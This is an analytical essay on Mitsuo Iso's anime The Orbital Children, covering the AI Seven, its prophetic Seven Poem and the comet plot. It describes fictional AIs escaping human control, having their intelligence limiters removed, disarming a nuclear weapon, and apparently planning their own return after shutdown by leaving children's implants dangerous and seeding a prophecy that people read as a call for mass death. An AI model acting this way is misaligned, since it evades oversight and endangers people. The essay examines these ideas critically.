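# Seven and the Seven Poem in Mitsuo Iso's The Orbital Children

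## The film, and what happened to Seven

*The Orbital Children* (in Japanese *Chikyūgai Shōnen Shōjo*, "Extraterrestrial Boys and Girls") is a science-fiction anime that the animator Mitsuo Iso wrote and directed. His earlier series, *Den-noh Coil* (2007), followed schoolchildren in a world of everyday augmented reality. Japanese cinemas showed *The Orbital Children* as two films, the first on 28 January 2022 and the second on 11 February, while Netflix released the whole story abroad on 28 January as six episodes. Netflix's page for the series lists one episode of 38 minutes and five of 30, a little over three hours in all. Henderson (2022), in *The Orbital Children*, treats the anime as a film that Netflix cut up, and calls the long opening episode the first act of the first movie.

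The story takes place in 2045, mostly aboard Anshin, a commercial space station about 350 km above the Earth. Japan built Anshin as a hotel, and Deegle, an American technology company that closely resembles Google, runs it. Dupree and Thomas note in *The Deep Themes of Orbital Children* that much of the station is unbuilt, understocked or unsafe. These faults matter when comet fragments hit the station and cut five children off from most of the crew. Touya Sagami, 14, is a hacker and the last child born on the Moon. Konoha Nanase, also 14, is his frail childhood friend and the only other Moon-born child still alive. Mina Misasa, 14, livestreams everything that happens to her, and her brother Hiroshi Tanegashima, 12, idolises Touya. Taiyo Tsukuba, 14, arrives with Mina and Hiroshi as a contest winner but secretly works for UN2.1, the story's successor to the United Nations. The adult with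 them is Nasa Houston, a 21-year-old nurse who turns out to belong to John Doe, the hacker group that has steered the comet towards Earth.

Touya is the Moon-born hacker with the implant and the grudge against Earth, and Taiyo is the agent who has come to arrest him. Some English-language accounts swap the two older boys' names in places.

### Seven's inventions and its destruction

The whole plot stems from Seven, an AI that no longer exists when the story opens. Seven operated on the Moon and, in the early 2030s, reached the highest intelligence of any AI in the story's history. Dupree and Jing (2022), in *The Orbital Children Ending Explained*, describe Seven as able to design systems far beyond what its human creators could manage, and at first many of its inventions helped people.

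The intelligence of Seven, an AI on the Moon, then surged. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Orbital Children, The* dates this to 2034. The story calls the resulting state "Lunatic", meaning that Seven's intelligence had risen beyond human understanding and control. Seven kept inventing, and its newer products killed thousands of people. Before humans destroyed it, Seven produced the Seven Poem, a mass of cryptic data that some people read as a prophecy that over a third of humanity must be eliminated.

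Beyond this, the story gives few details, partly because its authorities never disclosed the details of what they call the Lunatic Seven incident. People in 2045 know that products from Seven's last period caused accidents and that the UN judged the situation critical. They have no public account of how the products killed people or whether Seven foresaw it. The cause of the surge is also unclear. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, says it happened for no apparent reason.

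The story leaves open whether Seven deliberately turned on its makers. Reviewers often write that Seven "went rogue", and one of the characters thinks so too, but the deaths came from accidents, and nothing in the outline above requires Seven to have wanted anybody dead. SF Encyclopedia and Dupree and Jing both locate the trouble inside Seven, whose intelligence outran what Seven itself could handle. This is a different failure from humans losing control of it, although the two happened together. An AI that cannot manage its own intelligence might turn out lethal products without any plan, while one that has only escaped human control might still know exactly what it is doing. How viewers interpret the deaths will affect how trustworthy the Poem seems to them.

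How Seven ended is also uncertain. SF Encyclopedia describes it as "terminated", while Lost in Anime, a blog that reviewed the series as its author watched it, uses "euthanised". Dupree and Jing add that the chaos destroyed the Moon colony that housed Seven. The other accounts of the incident do not mention this, so it is safer not to rely on it.

Lost in Anime's *Chikyuugai Shounen Shoujo 06 End and Series Review* (2022) argues that Seven predicted its own death and did nothing to prevent it. This is the reviewer's inference after seeing the whole series. It fits the later episodes, in which Seven appears to have prepared for a time after its destruction. If correct, it would make the shutdown less of a human victory than the people who ordered it believed.

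### The implants

The story most closely follows Seven's work on a brain implant for children born on the Moon. Fifteen such children were born before lunar births were banned in 2031. The Moon's gravity, about a sixth of Earth's, proved lethal to growing bodies, and ten of the fifteen died by the age of three.

Seven's implant kept the remaining five alive. According to SF Encyclopedia, it adjusted the children's hormones, which low gravity had thrown out of balance. According to TV Tropes, it also regulated the nervous system and circulation. Children would need the implant while growing, and Seven designed it to break down harmlessly around puberty, into water and nitrogen according to TV Tropes. But the implants dissolved only partly, and the remnants were dangerous.

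Only Touya and Konoha are still alive in 2045, so three of the five children whom the implants saved have since died. Accounts of the series tend to cover these three only briefly. The explanation that fits the rest of the medical history is that they died in puberty, when their half-dissolved implants turned toxic. The two survivors now face the same danger. Of the thirteen children who died, then, low gravity killed the ten who never had an implant, and the implants killed the other three.

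Some summaries conflate the two. Ogiue Maniax's *Not a Circle, but a Sphere of ’Em* attributes the whole failure to sustain life in space to Seven. This is backwards for the ten infants, since the Moon was killing them and only Seven's device worked. The claim is partly fair for the other three, though even they lived about a decade longer than they would have without the device.

The dates explain why nobody caught the implant's fault in time. Touya is 14 in 2045, so he was about three when Seven's intelligence surged, and his implant was not due to dissolve for roughly another ten years. When it failed to dissolve, Seven, which had designed it, had already been shut down. Dupree and Thomas also place the discovery of the flaw after the shutdown. The dates suggest, but don't prove, that Seven designed the implant before or around the start of its Lunatic state. If so, the implant belongs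 with the inventions that helped people, and Seven's good work is harder to separate from its deadly work than the official history implies.

Nobody can now repair the implants or take them out. Dupree and Jing give the reason: Seven designed them, and no human understands the technology well enough. The children cannot even get compensation, because, as Dupree and Thomas point out, the company that made the implants has filed for bankruptcy. The two respond very differently. Konoha, whose implant is in the worse condition, goes quietly to her medical checks and seems to have accepted that she will die. Touya has not accepted it for either of them. (The last episodes give the partial dissolving a second explanation, since the remnants let the children communicate with the AI on the comet.)

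### The limiters, and why Touya removes them

After the incident, the UN set out to prevent another AI like Seven. According to TV Tropes, the UN had been reformed as UN2 in the 2020s. Its founders meant to use AI against crises such as climate change, and it has its own nuclear weapons. After 2034 it became UN2.1 and made intelligence limiters compulsory. These are 26 restrictions on how intelligent an AI may become, and removing one without authorization is a crime.

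AI designed the limiters, which is somewhat at odds with the policy's premise that humans should control how intelligent AI becomes. UN2.1 has not given up on AI, and people in 2045 still rely on it to run space stations and handle legal matters. Anshin has its own AI, called Twelve, whose name continues the old numbering and whose intelligence the limiters restrict.

Limiters came after Seven, so it had none to escape. A commenter on Lost in Anime's review of the finale supposed that limiter laws had held Seven back and driven it to look for a way around them. The mistake is easy to make, because the first AI the audience sees lose its limiters is Touya's. But it would turn the thousands of deaths into evidence that limiters do not work, when the deaths are only the reason for having them.

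Touya has been removing the limiters from his drone, a small spherical robot called Darkness Killer, or Dakky for short. Unless their implants are repaired, he and Konoha will probably die. Repairing them requires understanding a design that is beyond any human, and the only mind known to have understood it was Seven's. An AI that could do the job would have to be about as intelligent as Seven, and the limiters exist to prevent that. So he is illegally trying to turn Dakky into one. Dupree and Thomas write that he wants a new Lunatic AI that can work out how to fix the implants.

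To UN2.1, this looks like an attempt to repeat the worst AI disaster in history, and in a sense it is. Touya can't know that an AI with Seven's intelligence would stop at medicine, or that it would handle what it had become any better than Seven did. But he does know that obeying the law will probably kill him and Konoha. The law protects billions of people from a risk, but it almost certainly harms two children, and nobody has offered to share their burden.

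Taiyo comes to Anshin because Dakky's limiters are missing. Piedra (2022), in *Anime Review*, finds him implausible because he is a part-time member of UN2.1, the same age as most of the others, yet has the clearance to unlock higher levels of access for the children's AIs whenever it is convenient for the plot. This is a fair criticism of the plotting, but Taiyo's clearance also shows that the limiters can be removed with permission, and that the law governs who may give it.

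Taiyo and Touya's first disagreement is about Seven. Lost in Anime's *Chikyuugai Shounen Shoujo*, a review of the third and fourth episodes, describes Taiyo as seeing a rogue that people had to destroy to save humanity, and as blaming it for what Touya is going through now. Touya sees the being that gave him and Konoha a chance at life when they would otherwise have died by the age of three. He believes the people of Earth took away his future when they took away Seven. Both are describing the same implant, but Taiyo passes over the years of life it gave, and Touya says little about the thousands whom Seven's other products killed.

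Touya's motives are only partly medical. Dupree and Jing report that he also fantasizes about turning his new AI against the people of Earth, who he believes left him and Konoha to die for other people's mistakes.

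## The Seven Poem and the people who act on it

Touya resents Earth, and when he quarrels with the visitors he says that a third of the planet's people need to go. Lost in Anime recounts that Mina posts videos of him saying this online. The figure of a third comes from the Seven Poem, the data that Seven produced in its Lunatic state shortly before humans destroyed it.

### What people have made of the Poem

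TV Tropes describes the Seven Poem as equations and sentences that make no sense as they stand, and SlashFilm's *The Orbital Children Is A Complex, Thrilling Sci-Fi Adventure About Technology* calls it highly encrypted. People have deciphered only part of it. SF Encyclopedia quotes the passage that drives the plot: "36.79% of all human beings must be eliminated immediately". Seven also left a nonsense word, "FiTsZ", which some people think stands for an unpredictable future.

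An app for the wearable computers that have replaced phones also puts the Poem to everyday use, interpreting it as keywords and probabilities for events in the near future. Dupree and Thomas liken the Poem to Nostradamus and to horoscopes. Most people in 2045 regard it as occult nonsense, and only a few study it religiously, according to the anime review site Waifora. Nasa, the nurse, reads it as a hobby.

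The few have some evidence for their view. In a review for UK Anime Network, Ross Locksley (2025) writes that the Poem's predictions are frighteningly accurate up to the time of the story and that a cult formed around them. Netflix's synopsis of the fifth episode describes the Poem as a "harrowing prophecy", although the characters disagree about whether it is one.

Accounts of the series often round or misstate the figure of 36.79%, giving it as 36% or 36.9%. If the Earth has nine billion people, 36.79% of them is about 3.3 billion, which would leave 5.7 billion. Some reviewers write that John Doe's plan would kill millions, which is too low by a factor of about a thousand.

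The figure of 36.79% also equals 1/e, or 0.36788, expressed as a percentage to two decimal places. The constant e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms. When a quantity shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, 1/e of the original amount remains after a fixed period called the time constant. In the Poem, 36.79% is instead the share of people who go, while 63.21% stay. The match may be a coincidence.

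### A forecast, a warning or a command

The English "must" in the deciphered line can mean that something is bound to happen, that it has to happen for humanity to survive, or that somebody ought to do it. Reviewers have paraphrased the line in all three ways, and a believer would have to act quite differently depending on which is right.

TV Tropes treats the line as a statistical prediction that the Earth's population would fall by 36.79%. A forecast gives believers nothing to carry out, just as expecting a flood gives people no reason to open the dam. The word "immediately" is also hard to reconcile with this reading. Seven was gone by about 2034, and eleven years later the population has not dropped by a third, so either the forecast has already failed or the people who deciphered it got that word wrong.

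Waifora gives the line as a warning that humanity will not survive unless 36% of it is wiped out. Someone who believes this and wants humanity to survive has a reason to act. But meeting the condition wouldn't guarantee survival, because the remaining people could die out anyway. The warning also leaves open how the reduction should happen, so a believer ought to look for the least terrible way. Because Seven gave no reasons, as Waifora points out, nobody can check whether the condition is real.

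SF Encyclopedia's wording, taken by itself, sounds most like a command. A believer who obeys it must think Seven had the right to order people's deaths, and no amount of skill at prediction would give it that right. The word "immediately" fits a command, though John Doe would then be obeying it eleven years late.

John Doe mixes the three readings. Its members are as sure of the line as if it were a forecast, defend it as a condition for survival, and carry it out like an order.

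### John Doe's comet and the argument for it

John Doe is an international group of hackers who wear Guy Fawkes masks, like the real hacktivist collective Anonymous. They want the limiters abolished and, according to TV Tropes, treat Seven as a god that can guide humanity. Dupree and Jing call them a borderline religious sect whose members have spent years decoding the Poem.

Their weapon is a comet of the kind that companies in 2045 bring close to the Earth to harvest water and carbon. A robotic probe sprays each comet with tiny self-replicating machines, which spread into a film of computers and engines that uses the comet's water as propellant. Whoever controls the film can steer the comet. John Doe hijacked one, loaded a backup of Seven onto it and aimed it at the Earth. UN2.1 fires a nuclear weapon at it, but the AI on the comet disarms the weapon (Lost in Anime credits Nasa with disarming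 it).

The group's reasoning needs six steps:

1. Seven understood more than any human does.
2. Its predictions are therefore reliable.
3. People have deciphered and read the line correctly.
4. "Eliminated" means killed.
5. Overpopulation will otherwise destroy everyone.
6. Killing 36.79% of humanity is therefore justified.

The story supports the claim about Seven's understanding. As the comet approaches, no human knows how to repair the implants Seven designed. However, the Poem dates from the Lunatic state, when Seven was at its most intelligent but was also making products that killed thousands of people. A member of John Doe would say that the Poem is Seven's best work because it came last, but a sceptic could reply that the lethal products also came last.

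It is harder to tell whether the predictions are reliable. The Poem's record is apparently good, but keywords are easy to match to events after they have happened, and believers will remember the matches better than the misses. The app's probabilities need a stricter test. Of the events it rates at 70%, about 70% should occur. Passing would show only that the Poem predicts the near future well, and nobody can run the same test on a claim about the survival of the species.

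The implants are a better test of John Doe's case, which depends on Seven being both accurate and well-meaning. Their failure to dissolve fully weakens that case whether it was a mistake or deliberate. If it was a mistake, Seven misjudged how one small device would behave in a child's body over about ten years, which should be far easier to predict than the fate of humanity. If it was deliberate, as TV Tropes says, the failure doesn't count against Seven's foresight, but it means Seven was willing to endanger children for its plan.

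The group's reading of the line deserves some credit. Dupree and Jing report that its members worked out from the Poem that Seven had arranged its own return, which turns out to be true in the story. But they have only one sentence about 36.79% of humanity, and most of the Poem is still unreadable. The surrounding passages could hold a condition or an exception, or show that Seven was describing an option it had rejected. SlashFilm mentions another statement by Seven, that humanity had to leave its cradle to survive, which is also about what survival requires but doesn't involve killing.

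The word "eliminated" suggests killing, so John Doe's reading is understandable. But other accounts paraphrase the line as a fall in the Earth's population, which would also happen if people had fewer children or moved away. Humans have a colony on Mars by the 2040s, so moving away is plausible, and the ending depends on it. Alex Henderson (2022), in *The Orbital Children’s Rejection of Ecofascist Ideas*, concludes that Seven never thought wiping people out was right and that humans came up with that part themselves. Henderson infers this from the ending, so nobody on Anshin could have reached the same conclusion while the comet was approaching.

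Henderson mainly criticizes the claim about overpopulation, which the essay calls a myth. On this view, the damage comes mostly from industry and waste, including more than a billion tonnes of uneaten food a year, and talk of too many people shifts the blame onto the poor. If that's right, John Doe's plan targets the wrong cause, and the comet could kill people who contributed very little to the problem. The climate crisis is real in the story, but John Doe adds the claim that the number of people is the cause. The series never quite refutes this claim, since its ending still treats the 36.79% as something the Earth needed.

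But if John Doe is right about everything so far, killing 3.3 billion people is better than letting nine billion die, counting only deaths. This can be true even if extinction isn't certain. If p is the probability that everyone dies without the killing, doing nothing leads to p × 9 billion deaths on average, so the killing leads to fewer deaths whenever p is above 0.3679. (The threshold is the same as the Poem's figure, whatever the size of the population.) But this assumes that the killing is certain to save everyone else. If it has only a half chance of preventing the extinction, p has to be above about 0.54, and if it has no chance, no value of p is high enough.

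TV Tropes says that the comet was too small to kill a third of humanity even if it had hit, so by John Doe's own reasoning an impact would have killed a great many people without meeting the condition for saving the rest. He also compares the killing only with doing nothing. To justify the killing, he would have to rule out everything else that people might try, which he can't do from a single deciphered sentence.

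An AI can also predict well without wanting what is good for people. A forecaster who correctly predicts a famine isn't recommending one. John Doe takes Seven's prediction as advice, which makes sense only if Seven cared about the people concerned. According to a description from the series quoted on TV Tropes, Seven "only tries to understand the world through chronological cause and effect". An AI like that could correctly predict outcomes and still have no useful advice about which one to choose.

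Many people would reject the killing even if the numbers supported it, because the 3.3 billion are individuals who have not agreed to die. Henderson and Lost in Anime both see this as the centre of the story's case against John Doe, which is that the group cares about "humanity" but overlooks individual people. Touya shows how easily that happens. He had agreed with the figure when he knew hardly anyone from Earth, and he changes his mind after a few hours of trying to keep three of them alive, although nobody has refuted the Poem.

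### Nasa Houston and the fixed future

Nasa is the only member of John Doe whom the audience gets to know. She is an odd terrorist who draws little hearts on the children's medicine bottles. According to Dupree and Jing, she followed the deciphered predictions and took the job on Anshin to make sure that Seven's return succeeded.

Nasa has a theory about why people should defer to Seven, which a commenter on Lost in Anime's review of the finale sums up: human intelligence is defective and can't answer questions such as what life is or what came before the universe, so people invented gods to make up for it. Science then let them manage without gods, but it also led them to do terrible harm, and they turned to AI as a new all-knowing guide. If Nasa is right about the defect, human objections to the prophecy don't count for much, including the objection that it is monstrous. But humans also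 deciphered the line and decided what it meant, so her theory gives her as much reason to doubt John Doe's reading as to doubt anybody's objections.

When the others try to contact the AI on the comet, Nasa fights them off and destroys the antenna they need. She threatens them with a 3D-printed gun that turns out to be fake. According to TV Tropes, she puts on the whole act to discourage the children from fighting back. The combined AI of Touya's and Taiyo's drones then traps her in a compartment. Touya begs her not to open the airlock, but she says goodbye and opens it, and the escaping air carries her into space. She believes the Poem predicted her sacrifice.

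Dupree and Thomas observe that she has technically killed nobody but herself. Lost in Anime says that sparing the people aboard does not excuse an attempt to murder billions. That is the better judgment, because her kindness to the children is real but she shows such kindness only to the people around her.

A second, much harsher review on Waifora complains that prophecy is Nasa's entire motive and that it doesn't have to make sense. The series does rush her story, since she dies in the episode after she is exposed. But it is a real puzzle why she would need to smash an antenna if the future is fixed.

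Philosophers have argued since antiquity about a version of this called the idle argument. If a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he has no reason to call one. The usual reply is that his recovery can be fated and still depend on his calling the doctor. Nasa could say the same about the antenna: the comet will hit the Earth, partly because she stops the people who could have prevented it. Since she thinks the Poem predicted her death, she presumably thinks it predicted her sabotage as well.

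This makes her consistent, but it doesn't give her a reason to act. The sick man calls a doctor because he wants to get well. Nasa must likewise want what the comet will bring, or think that Seven has ordered it, and in either case she is as responsible for her choice as anyone else would be. Believing that the deaths were inevitable could not have been why she helped cause them, though it may have made her part in them easier to live with.

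Her case is also an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people believe it. The standard example is a bank run, in which a false rumour that a bank is about to fail leads its customers to withdraw their money all at once, and the bank fails. In the same way, the comet is heading for the Earth only because John Doe read the Poem and set out to fulfil it. Nasa reads that there will be a sacrifice, and she fulfils that prediction herself by opening the airlock.

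That should make people more careful about the Poem's record. A correct prediction is normally evidence that the predictor knows something, but it is much weaker evidence if believers have been arranging the results. The number of the Poem's earlier successes that came about this way is unknown. Seven might also have foreseen how readers would react and written the Poem accordingly. The Poem would then be partly a means of getting people to do things, and its accuracy would not show whether they should do them.

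Dupree and Thomas note that in her last seconds, Nasa urges Konoha not to accept the death that fate seems to have given her. This is hard to reconcile with everything else Nasa has done. People who hear a prediction can act to prevent it as well as to fulfil it, and she wants Konoha to prevent this one. Perhaps Nasa had stopped believing that the future was fixed. Or she may have believed that Konoha would live, and that the Poem required Nasa to tell her to.

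## Second Seven and how the prophecy comes true

Second Seven is the AI that John Doe built on the comet from a backup of Seven. It gets aboard Anshin well before Nasa breaks the antenna. Fragments of the comet carry its micromachines onto the hull, where they spread in an S-shaped circuit pattern. When Touya restarts Twelve, the station's own AI, in the fourth episode, the pattern begins to absorb it. A bulkhead closes and traps Mina where the air is running out. As Lost in Anime explains, Taiyo agrees to loosen the limiters on Touya's drone only if that drone merges with his own. The merged AI, Dark-Bright, destroys enough micromachines for Twelve to reopen the bulkhead. Twelve then shuts down, apparently for good.

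Meanwhile, UN2.1 has sent an attack ship, which it calls a rescue ship, to contain the micromachines. UN2.1 forbids their circuit pattern because the pattern is linked to Seven. UN2.1 then fires a nuclear weapon at the comet, but Second Seven hacks and disarms it. According to TV Tropes, the explosion's electromagnetic pulse would have threatened the station's electronics, so Second Seven also protects the people on Anshin, whether or not it means to.

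In the fifth episode, Nasa destroys the antenna, Taiyo lets Dark-Bright remove its last limiter, and Dark-Bright traps Nasa. After Nasa dies, Dark-Bright uses Konoha's implant instead of the antenna to communicate with Second Seven. The half-dissolved implants allow "quantum communication". SF Encyclopedia reports that another AI explains this after admitting that it doesn't quite understand it. The whale song Konoha has been hearing in space for much of the series turns out to have been Seven trying to reach her.

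The people on the station then argue about whether to connect Second Seven to the internet, and decide to. The connection removes the last limits on Second Seven, which agrees to turn the comet away from its collision course. Konoha's heart stops, and Touya links his implant to hers.

Dupree and Jing condense these events, so the two children seem to avert the impact by entering Second Seven's mind. In the series, the comet has already changed course when Touya enters Second Seven's mind, and he does so to save Konoha. Whatever changed Second Seven's mind about the comet therefore happened earlier, when Second Seven gained access to the internet.

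### What Second Seven was missing

Konoha works out what is wrong with Second Seven, which she calls a child. John Doe has let it see only information the group selected. The series calls this kind of sheltered state a "cradle", a word that also appears in the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's remark that humanity cannot live in its cradle forever.

Second Seven also lacks a frame that connects individual humans with humanity as a whole. A frame is the boundary around the information a mind considers when it reasons. Second Seven treats "humanity" as something to preserve and "humans" as something separate, so it does not count human deaths as damage to humanity. Dark-Bright notices this as early as the fourth episode. A planner with such a frame could drop the comet and record no loss as long as humanity still existed.

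A reader replying to Dupree and Jing compares the plan to apoptosis, in which a body kills some of its own cells so that the whole organism survives. The comparison explains why the plan could look sensible to Second Seven. It also shows that the plan ignores the fact that people, unlike skin cells, have wishes and experiences to lose.

The selected information and the missing frame can be separate faults, since a mind could know every fact about every person on Earth and still leave them all out of its calculation. Dupree and Thomas treat them as one fault, because John Doe never gave Second Seven the means to tell humans from humanity. The internet could show Second Seven what individual people are like, but somebody still had to persuade it that they matter to the question. In Henderson's account, Touya and Konoha do this by convincing it to join the concepts of humans and humanity.

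Dupree and Jing call this teaching the AI empathy. The same reader objects that Second Seven only came to consider humans as important as humanity. That seems more accurate, since Second Seven can change what it counts as important without feeling anything for the people concerned, and it later shows little feeling for Konoha.

### Capping intelligence and filtering knowledge

The story contains two ways of restricting an AI. The limiters cap how intelligent it may become, while John Doe filters what it knows.

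Capping AIs leaves the law-abiding ones too weak to resist Second Seven. It overwhelms Twelve, and the people on Anshin make progress against it only by removing the limiters from the drones. The law also doesn't stop John Doe, whose members built Second Seven on a comet without permission. UN2.1's remaining option is a nuclear weapon, which Second Seven can switch off.

Dark-Bright is an awkward argument for abolishing limiters, though, because Taiyo has the authority to remove them and does so in stages, only after tying Touya's drone to his own. A UN official could conclude from this that the law needs a faster way to grant permission.

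Filtering is more dangerous in the story because it leaves the AI's abilities intact. Second Seven can disarm a nuclear weapon in flight, but it has little information about people beyond what John Doe has given it. Greater intelligence doesn't correct the error, because Second Seven has nothing to check the group's account against and just reasons more efficiently from a bad starting point.

An AI with open access to knowledge isn't necessarily safe. The original Seven's products killed thousands of people, and the series doesn't make clear what Seven had seen. Lost in Anime supposes that Seven lived in a cradle too, which would make its failure another case of filtering. If that guess is wrong, Seven knew a great deal about the world and the disaster happened anyway. That disaster is the basis of the case for limiters, and the rescue on Anshin doesn't refute it. Even so, by the epilogue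 a new UN3.0, headquartered in Tallinn, has replaced UN2.1, and the limiter laws are gone.

### Whether the internet would make it worse

Opening the internet is easier to defend as a gamble than as a general policy. The people on Anshin believe that billions will die unless Second Seven changes its mind, and they have no other plan. But connecting Second Seven to the world's networks could have led to something worse than the comet. UN2.1 has a nuclear arsenal, and Second Seven has just shown that it can hack one of UN2.1's weapons.

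Dupree and Thomas raise a different worry, joking that in the real world the AI would become "incredibly racist like the Microsoft bot". They presumably mean Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its release in 2016, after users taught it to post racist messages. They add that the internet is itself selective, because only people who spend a lot of time online really live there. This second point is harder to answer, because it means Konoha may only have replaced a small biased sample with a huge one.

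The characters discuss how toxic the internet is. In the reply SlashFilm quotes, a character asks whether a child who sees only what suits your biases will grow up good, and whether a child who sees the world unfiltered will grow up bad. Lost in Anime, which credits Konoha with the argument, adds that a good parent lets the child see the world and trusts the lessons the child has already learned. But John Doe raised Second Seven, and the lessons it takes to the internet lead it toward conflict.

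Touya's history is also a problem for this reply. Waifora notes that the internet in 2045 is full of hostility and misinformation, and Henderson describes Touya as raised on it. That upbringing led him to agree with John Doe's figure, and he changed his mind only after he got to know people from Earth.

A better answer, which no character quite gives, is that Second Seven learns differently from Tay. Tay repeated what people typed, while Seven tried to understand the world through cause and effect, and a mind like that could read a hateful post as evidence about the person who wrote it. The internet also holds billions of people's accounts of their own lives, which John Doe's selection lacked. This answer depends on Second Seven already being a careful reader, and the people on Anshin couldn't have known that it was.

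### Konoha, Twelve and the end of the comet

In the sixth episode, Touya's uncle, the station's mayor, tries to restart Konoha's heart with a defibrillator. Touya, unconscious and joined to her through the implants, meets Twelve. Twelve has survived by merging with Second Seven and now translates Second Seven's thoughts into rough human language.

When Touya begs for the key to saving Konoha, Second Seven answers that "it's not important". Lost in Anime calls this the critical moment of the finale and concludes that the value of a single person is still alien to Second Seven. By then Second Seven has access to the whole internet and has already turned the comet, so if the reviewer is right, the new frame has changed less than most summaries suggest. The answer may also be a poor translation of what Seven means, since TV Tropes quotes a line from the series saying that Seven cannot explain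 in human language what is important.

Twelve helps Touya expand his intelligence beyond human limits. He begins to think in eleven dimensions and shares his thoughts with countless versions of himself in other timelines. Dupree and Jing say Seven became superintelligent the same way. Konoha is about to merge with Second Seven and leave her body because she believes it is her destiny. Touya persuades her to stay, and she realises that there are things Seven cannot predict. Her heart starts again. Both children's implants later dissolve properly.

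Anshin is already falling because its thrusters moved it to a lower orbit to avoid debris. Dark-Bright docks the station with the back of the comet, and the comet breaks up harmlessly in the atmosphere. The survivors escape in the Bungee, an observation module that normally hangs from the station on a cable. Dark-Bright spins the station to throw the module into a higher orbit at about four times Earth's gravity, then burns up with Anshin. Twelve has disappeared by then.

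Second Seven loses the comet, but SF Encyclopedia says that it survives, with an intelligence ten times that of the original Seven. Lost in Anime, by contrast, writes that it effectively committed suicide in the service of humanity. Half a year later, cryptic messages bring the children to the ruins of Linnahall, a concert hall in Tallinn, where they hear Second Seven calling from deep space and Touya wants to set off at once.

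The comet's break-up cools the Earth by about one degree. SF Encyclopedia attributes this to vaporised water and TV Tropes to a layer of dust. Dust is the more plausible cause, because fine particles high in the atmosphere reflect sunlight, whereas water vapour traps heat. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by roughly half a degree in this way, and the effect faded within a few years. The comet likewise gives people more time to deal with climate change but does not remove its causes.

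### How "eliminated" comes to mean "gone from Earth"

Mina livestreams most of the disaster. She starts the trip with about 100,000 followers and has 1.6 billion by the epilogue, when she performs in a crater on the Moon. Her fame gets young people interested in living in space. Touya and Konoha make it safer by developing implants that let children grow up there, and Touya names the business FiTsZ, after the nonsense word Seven left behind. Reusable rockets and space elevators carry the migrants. SF Encyclopedia gives an estimate that 36.79% of the population will emigrate within 50 years, which completes the prophecy.

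The Poem's sentence comes true if "eliminated" means removed from the Earth. The English word comes from a Latin verb for putting someone out of doors, though this isn't evidence about the Japanese original. "Must" also fits, either as a forecast or as a condition for saving the planet. "Immediately" does not fit, because the emigration would finish around 2095, some sixty years after Seven produced the Poem.

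About 3.3 billion people have to leave Earth, which is 66 million a year, or 180,000 a day, for half a century. Even then, Earth's population would fall by 36.79% only if births among the people who stay did no more than replace deaths.

Another reader of Dupree and Jing's article objects that the migrants will still consume resources in space, and that moving and supplying them could take more than they used on Earth. Someone in the same thread replies that people who can capture comets can get their materials from space, so a large enough Moon colony could support itself. That seems right for the long run, but Earth would have to provide the resources for the early decades, when the climate crisis is most urgent.

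### Did Seven plan all this?

In the epilogue, the children suspect that Seven intended the whole thing. Reviewers differ in how sure they are. Dupree and Thomas write that it "might have been" Seven's plan, Henderson writes that the series strongly implies it was, and SF Encyclopedia says that Seven had clearly planned it.

The implants are the best evidence that Seven planned to come back and to have someone to talk to. Their remnants let the children talk to Second Seven, a later copy of Seven, and dissolve once the conversation is over. Dupree and Thomas conclude that Seven left them undissolved on purpose, as does TV Tropes. Second Seven may instead have used an existing fault and then repaired it. But such a plan also explains fairly well why the Poem led John Doe to expect Seven's return and why Seven had tried to contact the children before.

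Dupree and Jing describe a much bigger plan, in which Seven arranged the faulty implants, John Doe and Nasa's betrayal so that Mina would become a star and lead people into space. They call the twist ludicrous but think it ties the story together because it explains Nasa's contradictory behaviour. Mina was about three when humans destroyed Seven. For this plan to work, Seven had to foresee that she would take up livestreaming, win a contest to visit Anshin and keep broadcasting while the station fell apart.

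The matching figure, which seems to support the bigger plan, is only an estimate made about six months after the disaster. Nobody could forecast fifty years of migration to a hundredth of a percent, which is 900,000 people out of nine billion. Whoever made the estimate may have had the Poem's number in mind. The Poem would also have seemed to come true if the comet had killed that many people, or if the birth rate had collapsed. And the children are judging in hindsight, when any chain of accidents that ends well can look planned.

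TV Tropes takes the comet's small size as a sign that Seven never meant it to kill a third of humanity. But John Doe chose the comet, and its members may have miscalculated. Second Seven was also on course to hit the Earth until people persuaded it not to. Seven could have hidden its plan from Second Seven, its own backup, but the plan would then have depended on a few frightened children winning an argument.

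If Seven did plan this, it did so without the consent of any of the children. If it left the implants half-dissolved to keep a channel open, it probably accepted that the other three children who had them would die. The plan probably also included the thousands of deaths caused by its last products, because those deaths led humans to destroy Seven and so helped make John Doe's cult possible. Seven would also have written a sentence that it expected people to read as a call for mass murder, and Nasa died acting on it.

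These may have been the fewest deaths that would save everybody else, but defending Seven on that basis repeats John Doe's argument with smaller numbers. It also treats humans as expendable for the sake of humanity, the mistake Touya and Konoha had to talk Second Seven out of. SF Encyclopedia says the series answers "No" to the question of whether the greater good can justify terrible deeds. But the same entry says Seven clearly planned everything, and if so, the happy ending depends on the greater good justifying these deaths.

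## What Iso has said about AI and predicting the future

Iso's first plot ended less happily than the finished series. A comet hits the Earth and destroys life there, and the only survivors, 50 children on a school trip to a space station, end up moving to the Moon. Iso described this version in an interview that the Japanese news site Gigazine published on 4 February 2022, a week after the series came out. He called the plot a 20th-century story and said others had already made so many dystopias that it was time to imagine a bright future.

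Iso's argument is about fiction, so it isn't evidence that he expects the real future to go well. A storyteller can tire of dystopias even if the future will be terrible. He also told Gigazine that he wanted to show technology making people happy, which is again a choice about what to depict.

### How the plot changed

Iso started the project at the beginning of 2014. He had been discussing his next work for several years with Tomohiko Iwase, a producer at Avex Pictures, and began writing a proposal after seeing *Gravity* (2013), a film about an astronaut stranded in orbit. The film convinced him that a story about space no longer had to be science fiction. The script took about five years and 100 drafts, compared with 30 for *Den-noh Coil*. Iso writes so many drafts because he tries different plots to find ones he hadn't thought of, then asks whether each would interest him as a viewer.

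Iso kept parts of the first plot in the series. Its two main characters were Touya and Nasa, a girl his age who survived the disaster. In the finished version, Nasa is seven years older, belongs to John Doe and tries to cause the disaster.

He also kept the move into space. The 50 children go to the Moon because the Earth is dead, while the migrants in the series leave a living planet because they want to. The ending changes the Seven Poem in the same way, so that people still leave the Earth but no longer have to die. The similarity may be accidental, since a writer with 100 drafts reuses a lot of material.

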